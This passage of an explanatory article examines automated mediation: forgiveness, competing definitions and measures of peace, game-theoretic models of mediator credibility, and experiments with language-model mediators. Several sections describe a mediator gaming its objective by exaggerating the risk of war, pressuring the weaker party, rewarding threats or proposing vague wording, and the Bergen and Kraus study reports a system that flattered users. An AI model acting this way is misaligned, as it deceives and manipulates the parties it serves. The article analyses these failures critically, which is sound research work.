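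Forgetting also differs from forgiving. In CoopEval's repeated games, players saw only the last three rounds, so they could not see older defections. Jane would stop resenting John if she forgot about the camera, but most philosophers would not say she had forgiven him. She can forgive him only while she remembers what he did, though she may forget it later. An operator who deletes old complaints from a trader's record gives the trader a fresh start but does not forgive the trader on the buyers' behalf.

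Jane can forgive John and still refuse to buy from him again. Most philosophers accept that forgiveness is possible without reconciliation, partly because otherwise a victim could forgive a dangerous repeat offender only by returning to the relationship. Reconciliation may also be possible without forgiveness, if Jane goes back to trading with John while still resenting him. Game theorists call a strategy forgiving when it returns to cooperation, whatever the player feels or thinks about the other player.

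Philosophers also discuss a moral version of being too generous. Someone who forgives too readily may condone the wrong by failing to resist it strongly enough. No formula sets the limit, because resisting a wrong may matter even when the offender will never have a chance to repeat it.

### Who has standing to forgive?

If a stranger said she had forgiven John for breaking Jane's camera, Jane might reasonably ask what it had to do with the stranger. Walker (2013), in *Third Parties and the Social Scaffolding of Forgiveness*, describes the widely accepted view that only the person wronged can forgive. A common argument compares forgiveness to cancelling a debt, which only the creditor can do. Many who hold this view would also let indirect victims forgive the harm to themselves. If Jane had borrowed the money for the camera from her sister, the sister could forgive John for her own loss, but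 not for Jane's.

Some philosophers, including Walker, think that certain third parties can forgive too. In *Taking it Personally*, Chaplin points out that people often talk this way, as when someone doubts she can forgive the woman who wronged her brother. Defenders of third-party forgiveness usually explain why the wrong matters personally to the third party by pointing to such a connection to the victim, or to a special commitment to fighting that type of wrong. *The Standing to Forgive* treats standing as a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another, and allows that third parties sometimes have it.

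None of these views gives much support to an automated mediator that declares John forgiven. The mediator has suffered no loss, has no relationship with Jane like a sister's, and is supposed to be neutral between Jane and John.

Jane's own agent has a better claim, since it acts for her. She could authorise it to accept 100 dollars and drop her legal claim, just as she could authorise a lawyer. But settling would not show whether she has forgiven John. Families sometimes say that they forgive a murderer on behalf of the dead, and critics ask how they can know what the victim would have wanted. Jane is alive, so an agent can ask her whether she forgives John.

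### Can a machine forgive or ask for forgiveness?

If someone wrongs an AI agent itself, for example by cheating it in a trade, whether the agent could forgive them depends partly on what forgiveness is. *Forgiveness* (Norlock, 2020) distinguishes accounts that treat it mainly as an inner change of heart from those that treat it mainly as a social practice, which releases or relieves the offender.

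On the first kind of account, an agent without resentment or anything like it has nothing to overcome. On the second, a machine comes closer to forgiving, because it can announce that it will no longer hold a defection against its partner and then keep its word. But this releases the partner only if the partner owed the machine something. When someone cheats Jane's agent, Jane loses the money. On the victim-only view, even a machine with a rich emotional life couldn't forgive that loss for her.

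Similar problems arise when a machine asks for forgiveness. If a software fault made Jane's agent defect and the agent wasn't to blame, most philosophers would say that John should excuse it. He may still blame Jane for using software that she knew was faulty, or the developer for selling it, and then the apology should come from them. The agent can still help in ways that don't require guilt, by reporting the fault, returning what it gained, and accepting a retaliation without striking back.

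### AI-written apologies

A mediator can give Jane an opportunity to forgive John without claiming to forgive him on her behalf. It can pass on John's apology when the two are not speaking, translate it, or tell Jane what he has offered to do. It could also help him write the apology. Researchers have begun to study how people respond to apologies that an AI system has written or delivered.

The evidence so far offers little insight into personal disputes. *Artificial Intelligence, Digital Tools and Forgiveness*, a September 2026 brief by Ufeoshi and colleagues for the Salam Institute, a peacebuilding organisation, cites studies showing that the tone, wording and even emojis in AI-generated apologies can change how willing people are to forgive. But the most tested uses are in settings such as customer service and crisis communication, and a customer who forgives a shop for a late parcel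 may only be deciding whether to order again. The brief also cites a 2021 study by Kim and Song, which found that how well an intelligent agent's apology restored trust depended on how the agent presented it and whom it held responsible for the failure.

The Salam Institute found no well-established AI intervention aimed at forgiveness between people. It also warns about apologies that read well but don't lead to any repair. Good wording can make an apology sound sincere, but its sincerity within the relationship depends on whether the offender accepts responsibility and acts on it. Because a language model can write a polished apology for someone who feels no remorse, polished wording may become weaker evidence of sincerity.

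This suggests a limited role for the software. It could ask John what he did, what he is sorry for and what he will do about it, and help him state his answers clearly. It should not add remorse he hasn't expressed or promises he hasn't made. Jane could then take the $100 and close the case without having to say she forgives him.

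## Why is peace hard to specify as an objective?

Anyone who builds an automated mediator has to decide whether a closed case counts as a success if one party still hasn't forgiven the other. Game theorists' models already include a score, such as points or the chance of war, but engineers have to find one. *Orienting AI Toward Peace* (Stray, 2023) proposes that engineers first define the goal of an intervention in a conflict, then find ways to measure it, and then feed the measurements back into systems such as chatbots, search engines and social media feeds.

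Peace is hard to specify as an objective because scholars disagree about what it is, and because training a system on a measurement favours whatever raises the measurement, including behaviour its designers would hate.

### Negative and positive peace

In 1969 Johan Galtung, one of the founders of peace research, named two ideas that people often confuse. Negative peace is the absence of direct violence. Positive peace also requires the absence of structural violence, his term for political, economic and social arrangements that keep people from meeting their basic needs or realising their potential. A town where nobody fights but one ethnic group is barred from owning land has only negative peace.

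*A working orientation for The Future of Peace* (Anderson, 2026) uses the Pax Romana to show the weakness of defining peace as only the absence of violence. Rome suppressed large-scale violence across its empire, but did so by conquest and by keeping enough soldiers to crush a revolt. A system that only minimised violence would rate this highly, and might even help the stronger side in a war to win quickly.

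Positive peace excludes peace imposed by a conqueror, but it is a demanding standard. Anderson cites a review of 23 influential definitions, which found that the absence of violence was the only element common to nearly all of them. Scholars variously add trust, the rule of law, political freedom, human rights, reconciliation and order. Some of these can conflict, as order and political freedom often do. To use positive peace as a goal, engineers would first have to decide what justice requires, which is what the parties in many wars are fighting about. Anderson describes a choice between definitions that are clear enough to measure but omit things many people consider essential, and definitions that are too broad to be useful.

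Scholars also disagree about what kind of thing peace is. Those who see it as a condition can measure it at one moment. Those who see it as a process look at the steps a society takes, though a peace process can run on schedule and still end in an agreement that nobody accepts. Others define peace by how people treat one another from day to day, which an engineer could assess only over years. The economist Kenneth Boulding defined "stable peace" as a situation where war is so unlikely that nobody takes it into account. Two countries that avoid war only because each has missiles pointed at the other may have no more casualties than two countries in a stable peace, so an engineer can't distinguish the two cases by counting casualties.

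### Resolving or transforming a conflict

Suppose the heating in a block of flats fails every winter. The tenants send the landlord angry messages and stop paying rent. An automated mediator persuades them to pay in return for a small discount and a promise to look at the boiler. The messages stop and the rent arrives, but the heating fails again the next winter, after the tenants have given up the rent strike that was their only leverage.

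Conflict resolution aims to end a dispute, while conflict transformation aims to change the relationships and conditions that produced it. Stray quotes the peacebuilder John Paul Lederach on people who distrusted the word "resolution" because, in their experience, quick solutions to deep problems brought good words but no real change. They said, "Conflicts happen for a reason," and feared that someone who offered to resolve a conflict might want to get rid of it just as they were raising a legitimate issue.

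Stray lists several traditions that distinguish good conflict from bad conflict instead of measuring how much conflict there is. Martin Luther King contrasted creative tension with violent tension, and some theorists of democracy want political opponents to treat each other as adversaries but not as enemies. If these traditions are right, a system that always de-escalates will sometimes do harm. A mediator built on these ideas would accept a rent strike and object only if someone smashed the landlord's windows.

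Transformation is also a poor default. Jane wants money for a camera and may never deal with John again, so a mediator who insisted on exploring how he treats his customers would waste her time. A mediator who decides that the tenants' grievance calls for deeper change has taken their side without the landlord's agreement. The parties can disagree about whether to settle a dispute or widen it, and a mediator who chooses for them will usually favour one of them.

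### Measures of peace

The simplest measure of peace is a count of violent incidents. The count falls when enemies reconcile, but also when one side flees, surrenders or is too frightened to resist. If it depends on reports, it also falls when victims stop reporting. An AI mediator could score well on this measure by persuading the weaker side to give in.

Online platforms usually measure success by counting agreements. On PARLe-OPC, for example, 70% of cases settle. A system could raise this rate by pressuring whichever party concedes more easily, or by proposing wording so vague that each side reads it differently. It could also propose deals like the one in John's insurance claim, which both parties sign happily because one of them misjudges the odds. The platform would record each of these agreements as a success, and problems would appear only later, when a party didn't pay.

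Tone is easier to measure than it used to be. The Dignity Index rates political speech from 1 to 8 according to how people talk about their opponents. In Stray's comparison, human raters were off by 0.52 points on average and the best language model by 0.64. But even a perfect rating measures only how someone speaks. A landlord's courteous eviction notice would score above a furious message from a tenant whose children sleep in their coats to keep warm. Tone is also what a language model can most easily change without helping anyone, because it can rewrite the messages, as GPT-4 did with the angry neighbour's complaint.

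Researchers often ask people to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they feel towards their own group and the opposing group, and use the gap between the ratings as a measure of polarisation. If people rate their own side 80 and the other side 20, the gap is 60. If they later rate their own side 50 and the other side still 20, the gap falls to 30, although they like their opponents no better than before.

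The best-known measure of peace for whole countries is the Global Peace Index, which combines many indicators into one score. *Word differences in news media of lower and higher peace countries* (Liebovitch, Powers and colleagues, 2023) notes that such indices often rest on incomplete data and average over very different regions. A government could improve its national score by calming the capital while a border province got worse. A country's score also depends heavily on the choice of index. Liebovitch and colleagues rescaled several indices so that the best of the countries they studied got 100 and the worst got 0. On the Global Peace Index, Tanzania scored 64 and the United States 33. On the Positive Peace Index, which measures the conditions for peace to flourish, Tanzania scored 19 and the United States 84.

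The Everyday Peace Indicators let the people who live in a place decide what peace means there. Residents might choose signs such as whether children walk to school alone. This makes it harder for an outsider to declare peace on their behalf, but an AI system given the list could work on the listed signs and neglect everything else. Residents of a divided town may also disagree about the signs. One group may feel safer when the police patrol at night, while the other stays indoors because of the patrols.

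### Measuring peace from the news

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing indicators by letting software find the signs of peace in the news. Liebovitch and colleagues trained a model on word counts from articles in English. They left each of ten countries out of the training data in turn, and the model correctly classified all ten as high-peace or low-peace. Words such as "game", "play" and "team" marked high-peace countries, while "government", "court" and "law" marked low-peace ones.

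Nobody knows whether such words help to cause peace or only reflect it, as Liebovitch and colleagues acknowledge. A newspaper could improve its country's score by replacing its court reports with football coverage, although courts are one of the main ways to settle disputes without violence. The model may also have learned to recognise wealth. All six countries in the high-peace group score at least 0.91 on the UN's Human Development Index, which covers health and living standards, and none of the four in the low-peace group scores above 0.59. The researchers had used that index, along with four others, to form the groups. Their model gave the United States 94 out of 100 for peace, about the same as Canada.

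A newer classifier is meant to capture how journalists write as well as what they write about. *Neural Networks Measure Peace Levels from News Data similar to Peace Indices* (Lara-Martínez, Obregón-Quintana et al., 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.86 between the classifier's scores and the Positive Peace Index. However, the 16 countries in the comparison fall into two clusters, with a wide gap between the United Kingdom and India. A model that only told the clusters apart, and ordered the countries within each at random, would still average a correlation of about 0.75.

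Lara-Martínez and colleagues say their model needs testing in other languages and cultures and doesn't capture a writer's intent. They still suggest that governments and national security agencies could use it as a "peace barometer" to spot unrest early. But a government could improve its reading by pressuring the press, without making the country more peaceful.

These classifiers are also moving towards everyday use. *AI Application Gives Users Real-Time Feedback on the Level of Peace* (2026) describes a tool for people who watch videos on social media, along with a classifier trained on about 700,000 news articles, each labelled with the peace level of the country it came from. An article from a low-peace country therefore counted as low-peace writing during training, even if it reported a successful ceasefire. Lara-Martínez and colleagues warn that single texts can give ambiguous or contradictory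 signals, and that a pattern emerges only across many texts.

### Why nobody believes a mediator who only wants peace

Suppose an operator could measure perfectly whether a fight broke out, and avoiding one were all that mattered. Kydd shows that a mediator trying to avoid a fight would still have difficulty, because the parties know that this is its goal.

In Kydd's model, one state holds 0.6 of a territory and a challenger holds the other 0.4. The challenger would win a war with probability 0.6, so it values a war at 0.6 minus its losses from fighting. Only the challenger knows how large those losses would be, and they are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. If they are below 0.2, the challenger would rather fight than accept the current division. The holder would lose 0.3 in a war and can offer the challenger a larger share to prevent one. A mediator has her own information,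 perhaps from spies, about whether the challenger is willing to fight, and this information is right 60% of the time.

If the holder believes what the mediator says, Kydd's formulas give these results:

| | She says the challenger will probably fight | She says it probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| **Share the holder offers** | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| **Chance of war if her information points to a fight** | 5% | 30% |
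| **Chance of war if her information points to no fight** | 3% | 20% |

Warning the holder that its opponent will fight makes war less likely, because the holder then offers more. A mediator who cares only about preventing war will therefore always give this warning, whatever she knows about the opponent. The holder can work this out, so it ignores her. When each side is unsure about the other, she has the same reason to warn both, and neither has reason to believe her.

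In this model, the side holding the territory can trust a mediator's warnings only if she also cares about how much territory it keeps, because she then has a reason to say when a concession seems unnecessary. If a war would hurt her as much as it would hurt the holder, she must care about the holder's share at least 78% as much as the holder does, but no more than 138% as much. Above that limit, she would advise the holder to stand firm even when she expected a fight. A mediator with no preference about the terms, whom most people would call neutral, has no credibility.

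Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to mediate. He sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, Argentina's leader, that Britain would fight and that the United States would support it. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig, who later wrote that his sympathy was with the British, would have had reason to give it even if he had thought Britain was bluffing.

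In June 1999, after months of NATO bombing over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade to see the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic. According to a Russian source, the Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed the warning because Russia sided with Serbia and didn't want it to concede more than necessary.

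Other explanations are possible. Kydd mentions a scholar who doubts that Russia still sided with Milosevic by then or that the threat of invasion mattered much. Neither envoy was neutral, so the two cases can't show that a neutral one would have failed. Kydd also cites a broader study by Gelpi, who found that a state in a crisis did worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits the idea that allies can talk each other into concessions. But many of those mediators were great powers, and Kydd concedes that they may have used rewards and threats instead of information.

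The model covers only one of a mediator's tasks, telling one side how determined the other is, but it still matters for software. A program trained to minimise fights may learn to exaggerate the danger of refusing a deal. Parties who know about this training would be right to discount the program's warnings, including the accurate ones.

### How rewarding calm can reward threats

A mediator whose only goal is calm also gives the parties a reason to be difficult. Suppose Jane and John have repeated disputes, each over 100 dollars, and the operator scores the mediator on how many end without a fight. Before each dispute, either party can pay 5 dollars for a lawyer's letter that threatens to sue. If they went to court and only one had a lawyer, that person would end up with 70 dollars and the other with nothing. If both had lawyers, or neither did, each would end up with 35 dollars after the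 costs of the fight.

To avoid every fight, the mediator gives 70 dollars to a party who threatens and 30 to one who doesn't, and splits the money equally in all other cases. The table shows what each is left with after paying for any letter, with Jane first:

| | John stays calm | John threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **Jane stays calm** | 50, 50 | 30, 65 |
| **Jane threatens** | 65, 30 | 45, 45 |

The mediator has a perfect record, since no dispute ends in court. But it has put Jane and John in a prisoner's dilemma, so each pays for a letter and ends up with 45 dollars instead of 50. They would still pay if a letter cost 19 dollars, leaving them with 31 dollars each. If only one of them can afford a lawyer, that person gets more than twice as much as the other in every dispute.

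If the mediator always proposed an equal split, the parties would have no reason to threaten each other. But a party who already had a letter would turn down 50 dollars and go to court for 70, which would hurt the mediator's record.

### Peace talks and arms races

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem for states that arm in secret. Its model adds a stage before the dispute over the oil field, when each state decides whether to pay to become strong. The risk of war discourages arming, because two strong states that fight get only 0.35 each. Anything that helps strong states avoid war therefore makes arming more attractive.

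Suppose that arming costs 0.125 and that the states bargain without talking first. Strong states demand 0.7. Weak states settle for 0.3 against a strong opponent and split equally with a weak one, so only two strong states fight. In equilibrium, arming and staying weak pay equally well, which happens when

chance that a state arms = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is what a state gains by arming if its opponent is weak, and *b* is what it loses by arming if its opponent is strong:

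*a* = (0.7 − 0.125) − 0.5 = 0.075

*b* = 0.3 − (0.35 − 0.125) = 0.075

Each state therefore arms half the time, and a quarter of disputes end in war.

If states hold direct talks before they bargain and half of them are strong, the best possible talks bring one strong pair in five to an equal split, so 80% of disputes end peacefully instead of 75%. But a strong state can then expect 0.38 instead of 0.35 against another strong state, which lowers *b* to 0.045 and makes arming the better choice. The incentive to arm doesn't fade as arming spreads, because the talks then settle a larger proportion of disputes between strong states.

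If more than 57% of states were strong, all would accept an equal split, and none would have a reason to pay for weapons. No level of arming is stable, so Meirowitz and colleagues conclude that the states can't keep using the talks this well. The states may treat the talks as meaningless and gain nothing from them, or they may end up in the worst outcome, where both always arm and always fight.

The best mediator from the oil field dispute avoids this. It sometimes offers a weak state an equal split with a strong one, which makes being weak less of a disadvantage. With arming at 0.125, each state then arms about 44% of the time, and about 16% of disputes end in war. The mediator ignores arming and tries only to settle the current dispute. But to get honest reports, it has to limit what a weak state could gain by pretending to be strong, which also limits the gain from becoming strong. Meirowitz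 and colleagues prove that a mediator with an explicit mandate to discourage arming could do no better without outside information or money.

They also report that in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003, government armies averaged about 274,000 troops where the sides only negotiated directly and 124,000 where they had a mediator. This fits the theory, but governments with large armies may simply be less willing to accept a mediator. Casella and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the theory either, because they assigned strength at random, so the players had no chance to arm.

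### What could designers aim for instead?

One remedy is to forbid the mediator to lie. The parties could believe a program if they could check that it reports its evidence honestly, whatever the effect on the chance of war. But honesty doesn't always bring more peace. In Kydd's example, the chance of war is 12.5% whether the holder gets honest advice or none. The advice only helps the holder make the larger offer when the danger is greater. If the challenger's cost of fighting could be as high as 0.6, honest advice would lower the chance of war from 25% to about 22%. If the cost could be no higher than 0.3, the holder would offer enough to rule out war without advice, and honest advice would raise the chance from zero to about 3%, because the holder would offer less after good news. A designer who insists on honesty has to accept such cases. The rule must also cover omissions, or the program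 could frighten both sides by telling each only the alarming facts.

Consent is another safeguard, but the freedom to refuse only protects a party from terms worse than its disagreement point, which is what it would get in a fight. A threat can lower that point. For example, when John threatens and Jane doesn't, she freely accepts 30 dollars because she would get nothing in court.

An operator could also use several measures at once, such as whether the parties agreed, whether they kept to the terms for a year, and what each thought of the result. It would be harder for a system to do well on all of them with a single trick. But if the operator adds the scores together, a big improvement in politeness can make up for a bad settlement, so it is safer to set a minimum for each measure. Some measurements also have to continue for months. Stray describes a four-month study that removes possibly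 polarising posts from people's feeds and surveys their feelings over time, and notes that users can take three to six months to react fully to a change in what a platform recommends.

More measures won't settle a disagreement about what peace is. Liebovitch and colleagues found that their models classified countries at the extremes very well, where the five peace indices mostly agree. When they added a middle group, the models classified only 39–61% of countries correctly. A set of measures for mediation may likewise separate clear failures from clear successes but be of little use for judging the ordinary settlements in between.

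The parties could choose the measures themselves, in the spirit of the Everyday Peace Indicators. Before the talks, the mediator could ask Jane and John privately what they would like to be true in six months. She might want the money in her account, and he might want to keep his seller's rating. This seems better than training a system on approval ratings, which can reward flattery, or on how far the parties' views converge, which can reward pushing them towards any shared position. But it can't work if one side wants the other to disappear, and people who have put up with an injustice for years may ask for very little.

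The most modest goal is a fair process. The mediator would pass on messages accurately, give both sides the same chance to speak, explain how it chooses its proposals and stop when either side wants to. An auditor could check most of this from the transcript, without a theory of peace. Meirowitz and colleagues' results give some support to this narrow role, since their mediator discouraged arming without trying to. However, Anderson warns that a society can follow a peace process without reaching a peace that lasts or that people accept as legitimate. Equal speaking time also does little for a tenant who has no lawyer when the landlord has one.

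Anderson adopts no definition of peace for her research programme at the World Peace Foundation, but begins by ruling out pacification, state security and stability maintained through coercion. Designers could likewise list results that never count as a success, such as a complaint withdrawn out of fear, and leave the parties to judge the rest. This would work well enough in a dispute over a broken camera, but it would give much less guidance in a civil war, where the government and the rebels each regard the other's use of force as coercion and their own as defence.

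## How well do language models mediate disputes?

Researchers have tested how well language models mediate by counting settlements, measuring the parties' anger, asking outsiders which mediator's message they prefer, and having other language models rate how closely the parties agree. On most of these measures, language models do at least as well as people with no training in mediation. But none of the experiments with human participants described below shows that a model settles more disputes than the parties would on their own.

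### A live test with human sellers

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people online to play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller believes the buyer misread the listing and has refused a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies. Each participant first divided 100 points among these issues, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 by getting what they had valued most.

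Hale and Gratch always used GPT-4o as the buyer so that there would be a conflict to mediate. In earlier disputes with the same scenario, talks usually failed when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger, but many human buyers never got angry.

Fifty-nine sellers had no mediator, 50 had a human mediator and 55 had an AI mediator. The human mediators were online workers with no professional training. Human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, which were to step in if the parties traded insults, got stuck, misunderstood each other or made impossible demands. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated the need for mediation from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote the intervention.

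Someone walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. An experiment would need about 800 sellers in each group to detect a seven-point difference reliably.

The AI mediator seemed to calm the sellers. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in their messages on a scale from 0 to 1, and Hale and Gratch compared what sellers wrote just before and just after each intervention. Anger, fear and sadness together fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator, but did not fall significantly with a human one. Angry people may also calm down without help, so Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. The sellers' negative emotions did not fall significantly at those points.

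GPT-4.1's ratings are the weak part of this result. When people rated 50 of the sellers' messages, their anger ratings agreed moderately with GPT-4.1's (a correlation of 0.58), but their fear ratings hardly agreed (0.03). Yet fear contributed about as much as anger to the difference between the mediators. Joy and compassion also rose with the AI mediator, from 0.09 to 0.14, but the difference between the three groups could be due to chance.

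### Finding trades

A mediator can also help by finding trades that benefit both sides. Hale and Gratch measured how much room each dispute had for such trades by comparing the two parties' lists of points, **b** for the buyer and **s** for the seller:

integrative potential = 1 − (**b** · **s**) ÷ (|**b**| × |**s**|)

The result is 0 if both sides have the same priorities and rises as their priorities diverge. GPT-4o's buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 16 to getting the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping its own review up and 13 to an apology. The result is about 0.01 for a seller who gives 70 points to avoiding a refund and 10 to each of the other issues, because both sides care most about the refund and only one can win it. The result is 0.59 for a seller who gives 70 points to getting the buyer's review removed and 10 to each of the other issues. This seller can pay a full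 refund in return for the removal, so the buyer gains 57 points and gives up 14, while the seller gains 70 and gives up 10.

The more room a dispute had for trades, the better the AI mediator did compared with the human ones. This pattern was statistically significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) and just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for both sides' combined points (p = 0.056). That is suggestive, but a walk-out counted as zero points, so higher scores could come from better deals, more deals, or both. Hale and Gratch also left the unmediated disputes out of this comparison, so it doesn't show that the AI mediator found more trades than the parties would have found alone.

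The AI mediator might do better because it proposes trades more often. In the transcripts, it did so at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one dispute it offered two complete packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise, and the seller would remove the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and both would post neutral updates. In another dispute, a human mediator told the pair only that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises".

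However, both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its 100 points. In a real dispute, a mediator would have to ask the parties, who would have the same reasons to misstate their wishes as Jane and John had in blind bidding. Some parties may also not know their own priorities. When the sellers divided their points again after the dispute, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.58 with the old one.

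The exercise ended when someone accepted a deal or walked away, so nobody had to pay a refund or keep a promise. A real business owner facing a bad review might be harder to calm. Hale and Gratch say trained mediators would be the right comparison for professional use. Their AI mediator ran on August 2025 versions of GPT-5, so newer models remain untested in this setting.

### Knowing when to step in

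Earlier studies tested an easier task, reading a dispute from the outside and writing a sensible response. In 2024, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 invented disputes of four messages each. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each message rated GPT-4o's at least as good as the human ones in 84% of cases. Its advantage was smaller in choosing an approach, such as calming the parties or asking for more facts. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, and saw no difference in 9. None of the writers or evaluators had experience in mediation.

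The jersey dispute comes from KODIS, an open collection of simulated disputes. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used 1,782 of its conversations between people to test whether GPT-4 could tell when the parties needed a mediator. After each exchange, GPT-4 rated how serious the situation was from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.2 in those that settled. They were also higher when the participants later reported more frustration, although GPT-4 never saw those reports. But the averages cover whole conversations, including the last messages of people who were already giving up, so they are better evidence that GPT-4 can recognise when talks are failing than that it can predict failure.

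Hale and colleagues then asked 106 online workers to compare an intervention by GPT-4 with one by an untrained person in the same dispute. The workers preferred GPT-4's by 71 votes to 35. The comparison covered 20 disputes in which both chose to intervene, so it left out any case where one of them would have interrupted needlessly.

No disputant read those messages. For their second study, Hale and colleagues collected 98 new disputes in which people played the buyer, the seller and the mediator. The mediators were again untrained. The parties settled 81% of disputes when the mediator spoke and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could be due to chance. The mediators also rated their own work more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

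Hale and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the transcripts without the mediators' messages and had it mark where it would have stepped in. Among the mediators whose timing was most like GPT-4o's, 11% of disputes ended in failure, compared with 29% among the rest. The researchers conclude that people who mediate more like the model get better results, and that the model itself shows promise.

The link between acting like GPT-4o and success could appear even if nothing the mediators did had any effect. In an easy dispute, both the mediator and GPT-4o will mostly stay silent, which the measure counts as agreement, and easy disputes also tend to settle. A second comparison partly avoids this problem by covering only disputes in which the mediator spoke. Disputes failed less often when the mediator and GPT-4o had the same reason for intervening at a given point. But mediators who understand a dispute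 well may be working on an easier one. Hale and colleagues say that only a test with the model in the conversation could settle the question.

Human buyers and sellers fail to agree in about one in five of these disputes. In Hale and Gratch's later experiment, with GPT-4o as the buyer, about half of the unmediated disputes ended without agreement. GPT-4o was evidently a tougher opponent than most people, so a mediator able to calm sellers facing it might do better or worse with two human parties.

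### Preparing people before they meet

Mediators often speak to each party alone before bringing them together. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% held no substantive conversations of this kind in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built a system to hold these conversations and compared it with human mediators.

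The system has four parts, all running on GPT-4o. The first estimates what the person wants and how they feel. The second holds the conversation, and the third checks each message before the person sees it. The fourth writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint meeting. Thirty-eight students imagined a dispute with two flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes with the system, and the other 18 spent the same time with a human mediator.

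Trust in the mediator rose by a similar amount in both groups, from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5 with the system and from 3.1 to 3.7 with a human. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone also rose similarly in both. The system estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. The groups were too small to establish that the system and the human mediators are equally good. Some students' answers also seem to be missing, since the averages that Bergen and Kraus report fit whole-number ratings from 15 and 11 students, but not from 20 and 18.

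After talking to a human mediator, the students rated the three issues as 0.36 points less important on average than before. After talking to the system, they rated them as 0.20 points more important. Bergen and Kraus took this as a sign that the system was making people more entrenched, and they suspected flattery. The system affirmed the students in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Models' tendency to agree with and flatter the person they are talking to is called sycophancy. It is a larger problem for assistants that advise only one party, but a mediator who meets the parties separately can also flatter and agree with each of them.

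The checker had let nearly all of this through, rejecting only 2.6% of messages, because a single encouraging remark is harmless and it never judged the conversation as a whole. Bergen and Kraus made the checker stricter and rewrote the instructions so that the system would challenge vague answers, ask how a flatmate might see things and test unrealistic hopes. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, and the checker rejected 22.2% of drafts.

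That solved the problem they had measured, but they don't report whether the new students became more flexible. Trust rose less than before, from 3.0 to 3.4, and this time the increase could be due to chance. People may like a mediator less for questioning them, even if the questions prepare them better. Neither study included a joint meeting, so the effect on settlements is unknown.

### Consensus tracking

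Experiments on people are slow and expensive. Hale and colleagues needed 294 participants to produce 98 disputes. Many researchers have therefore let language models play the disputants as well as the mediator, which lets them run thousands of disputes and repeat the same one with and without a mediator. However, they then need an automatic way to score the results.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) used six training exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, each with several parties and several topics. In one, a drug company and a health insurer negotiate a contract for a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, and the mediator could speak after any turn. Full agreement on every topic is rare in such talks, so the study measured how consensus rose and fell throughout.

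Suppose Jane and John bring the courier into their dispute over the broken camera, and the three discuss who pays and who collects the camera. Consensus tracking then works as follows:

1. The researchers record each party's starting position on each topic.
2. After each message, GPT-4.1 updates the speaker's position on any topic the message mentions. All other positions stay as they were.
3. GPT-4.1 rates how far the speaker now agrees with each of the others on each topic, from 0 to 1. Each rating is an average over five criteria, which are shared goals, a common understanding of the problem, agreement on terms, a willing tone and a similar way of making decisions.
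4. The program averages the ratings over all pairs and topics.

Suppose the ratings on payment start at 0.2 for Jane and John, 0.4 for Jane and the courier, and 0.3 for John and the courier, an average of 0.3. The courier then offers to pay half. Jane's rating with the courier rises to 0.7 and John's to 0.6, but the rating between Jane and John stays at 0.2, so the average becomes 0.5. If the average on collection stays at 0.6, total consensus rises from 0.45 to 0.55. To score a whole conversation, Liu and colleagues subtract the average consensus over the first ten turns from the average over the last ten.

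Only one of the five criteria is about terms. Two parties who score 0.8 on the other four and 0 on terms still get 0.64 overall, so a mediator can raise the consensus score considerably by making people pleasant to each other without bringing them any closer to agreement on money.

The table shows how many percentage points consensus rose for each approach the simulated parties took to the dispute. GPT-4.1 mediated with either simple instructions or instructions drawn from mediation theory. The theory-based version checked for problems such as anger or misunderstanding, then chose the best of three possible responses.

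| Parties' approach | No mediator | Simple instructions | Mediation theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accommodating** | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| **Avoiding hard topics** | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| **No set approach** | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| **Competing** | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The more elaborate mediator helped when the parties were competing but made things worse when they preferred to avoid difficult topics. Parties who avoided difficult topics were settling the easy issues first, and Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. When the parties had no set approach, the mediator made no difference. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations and has no margin of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

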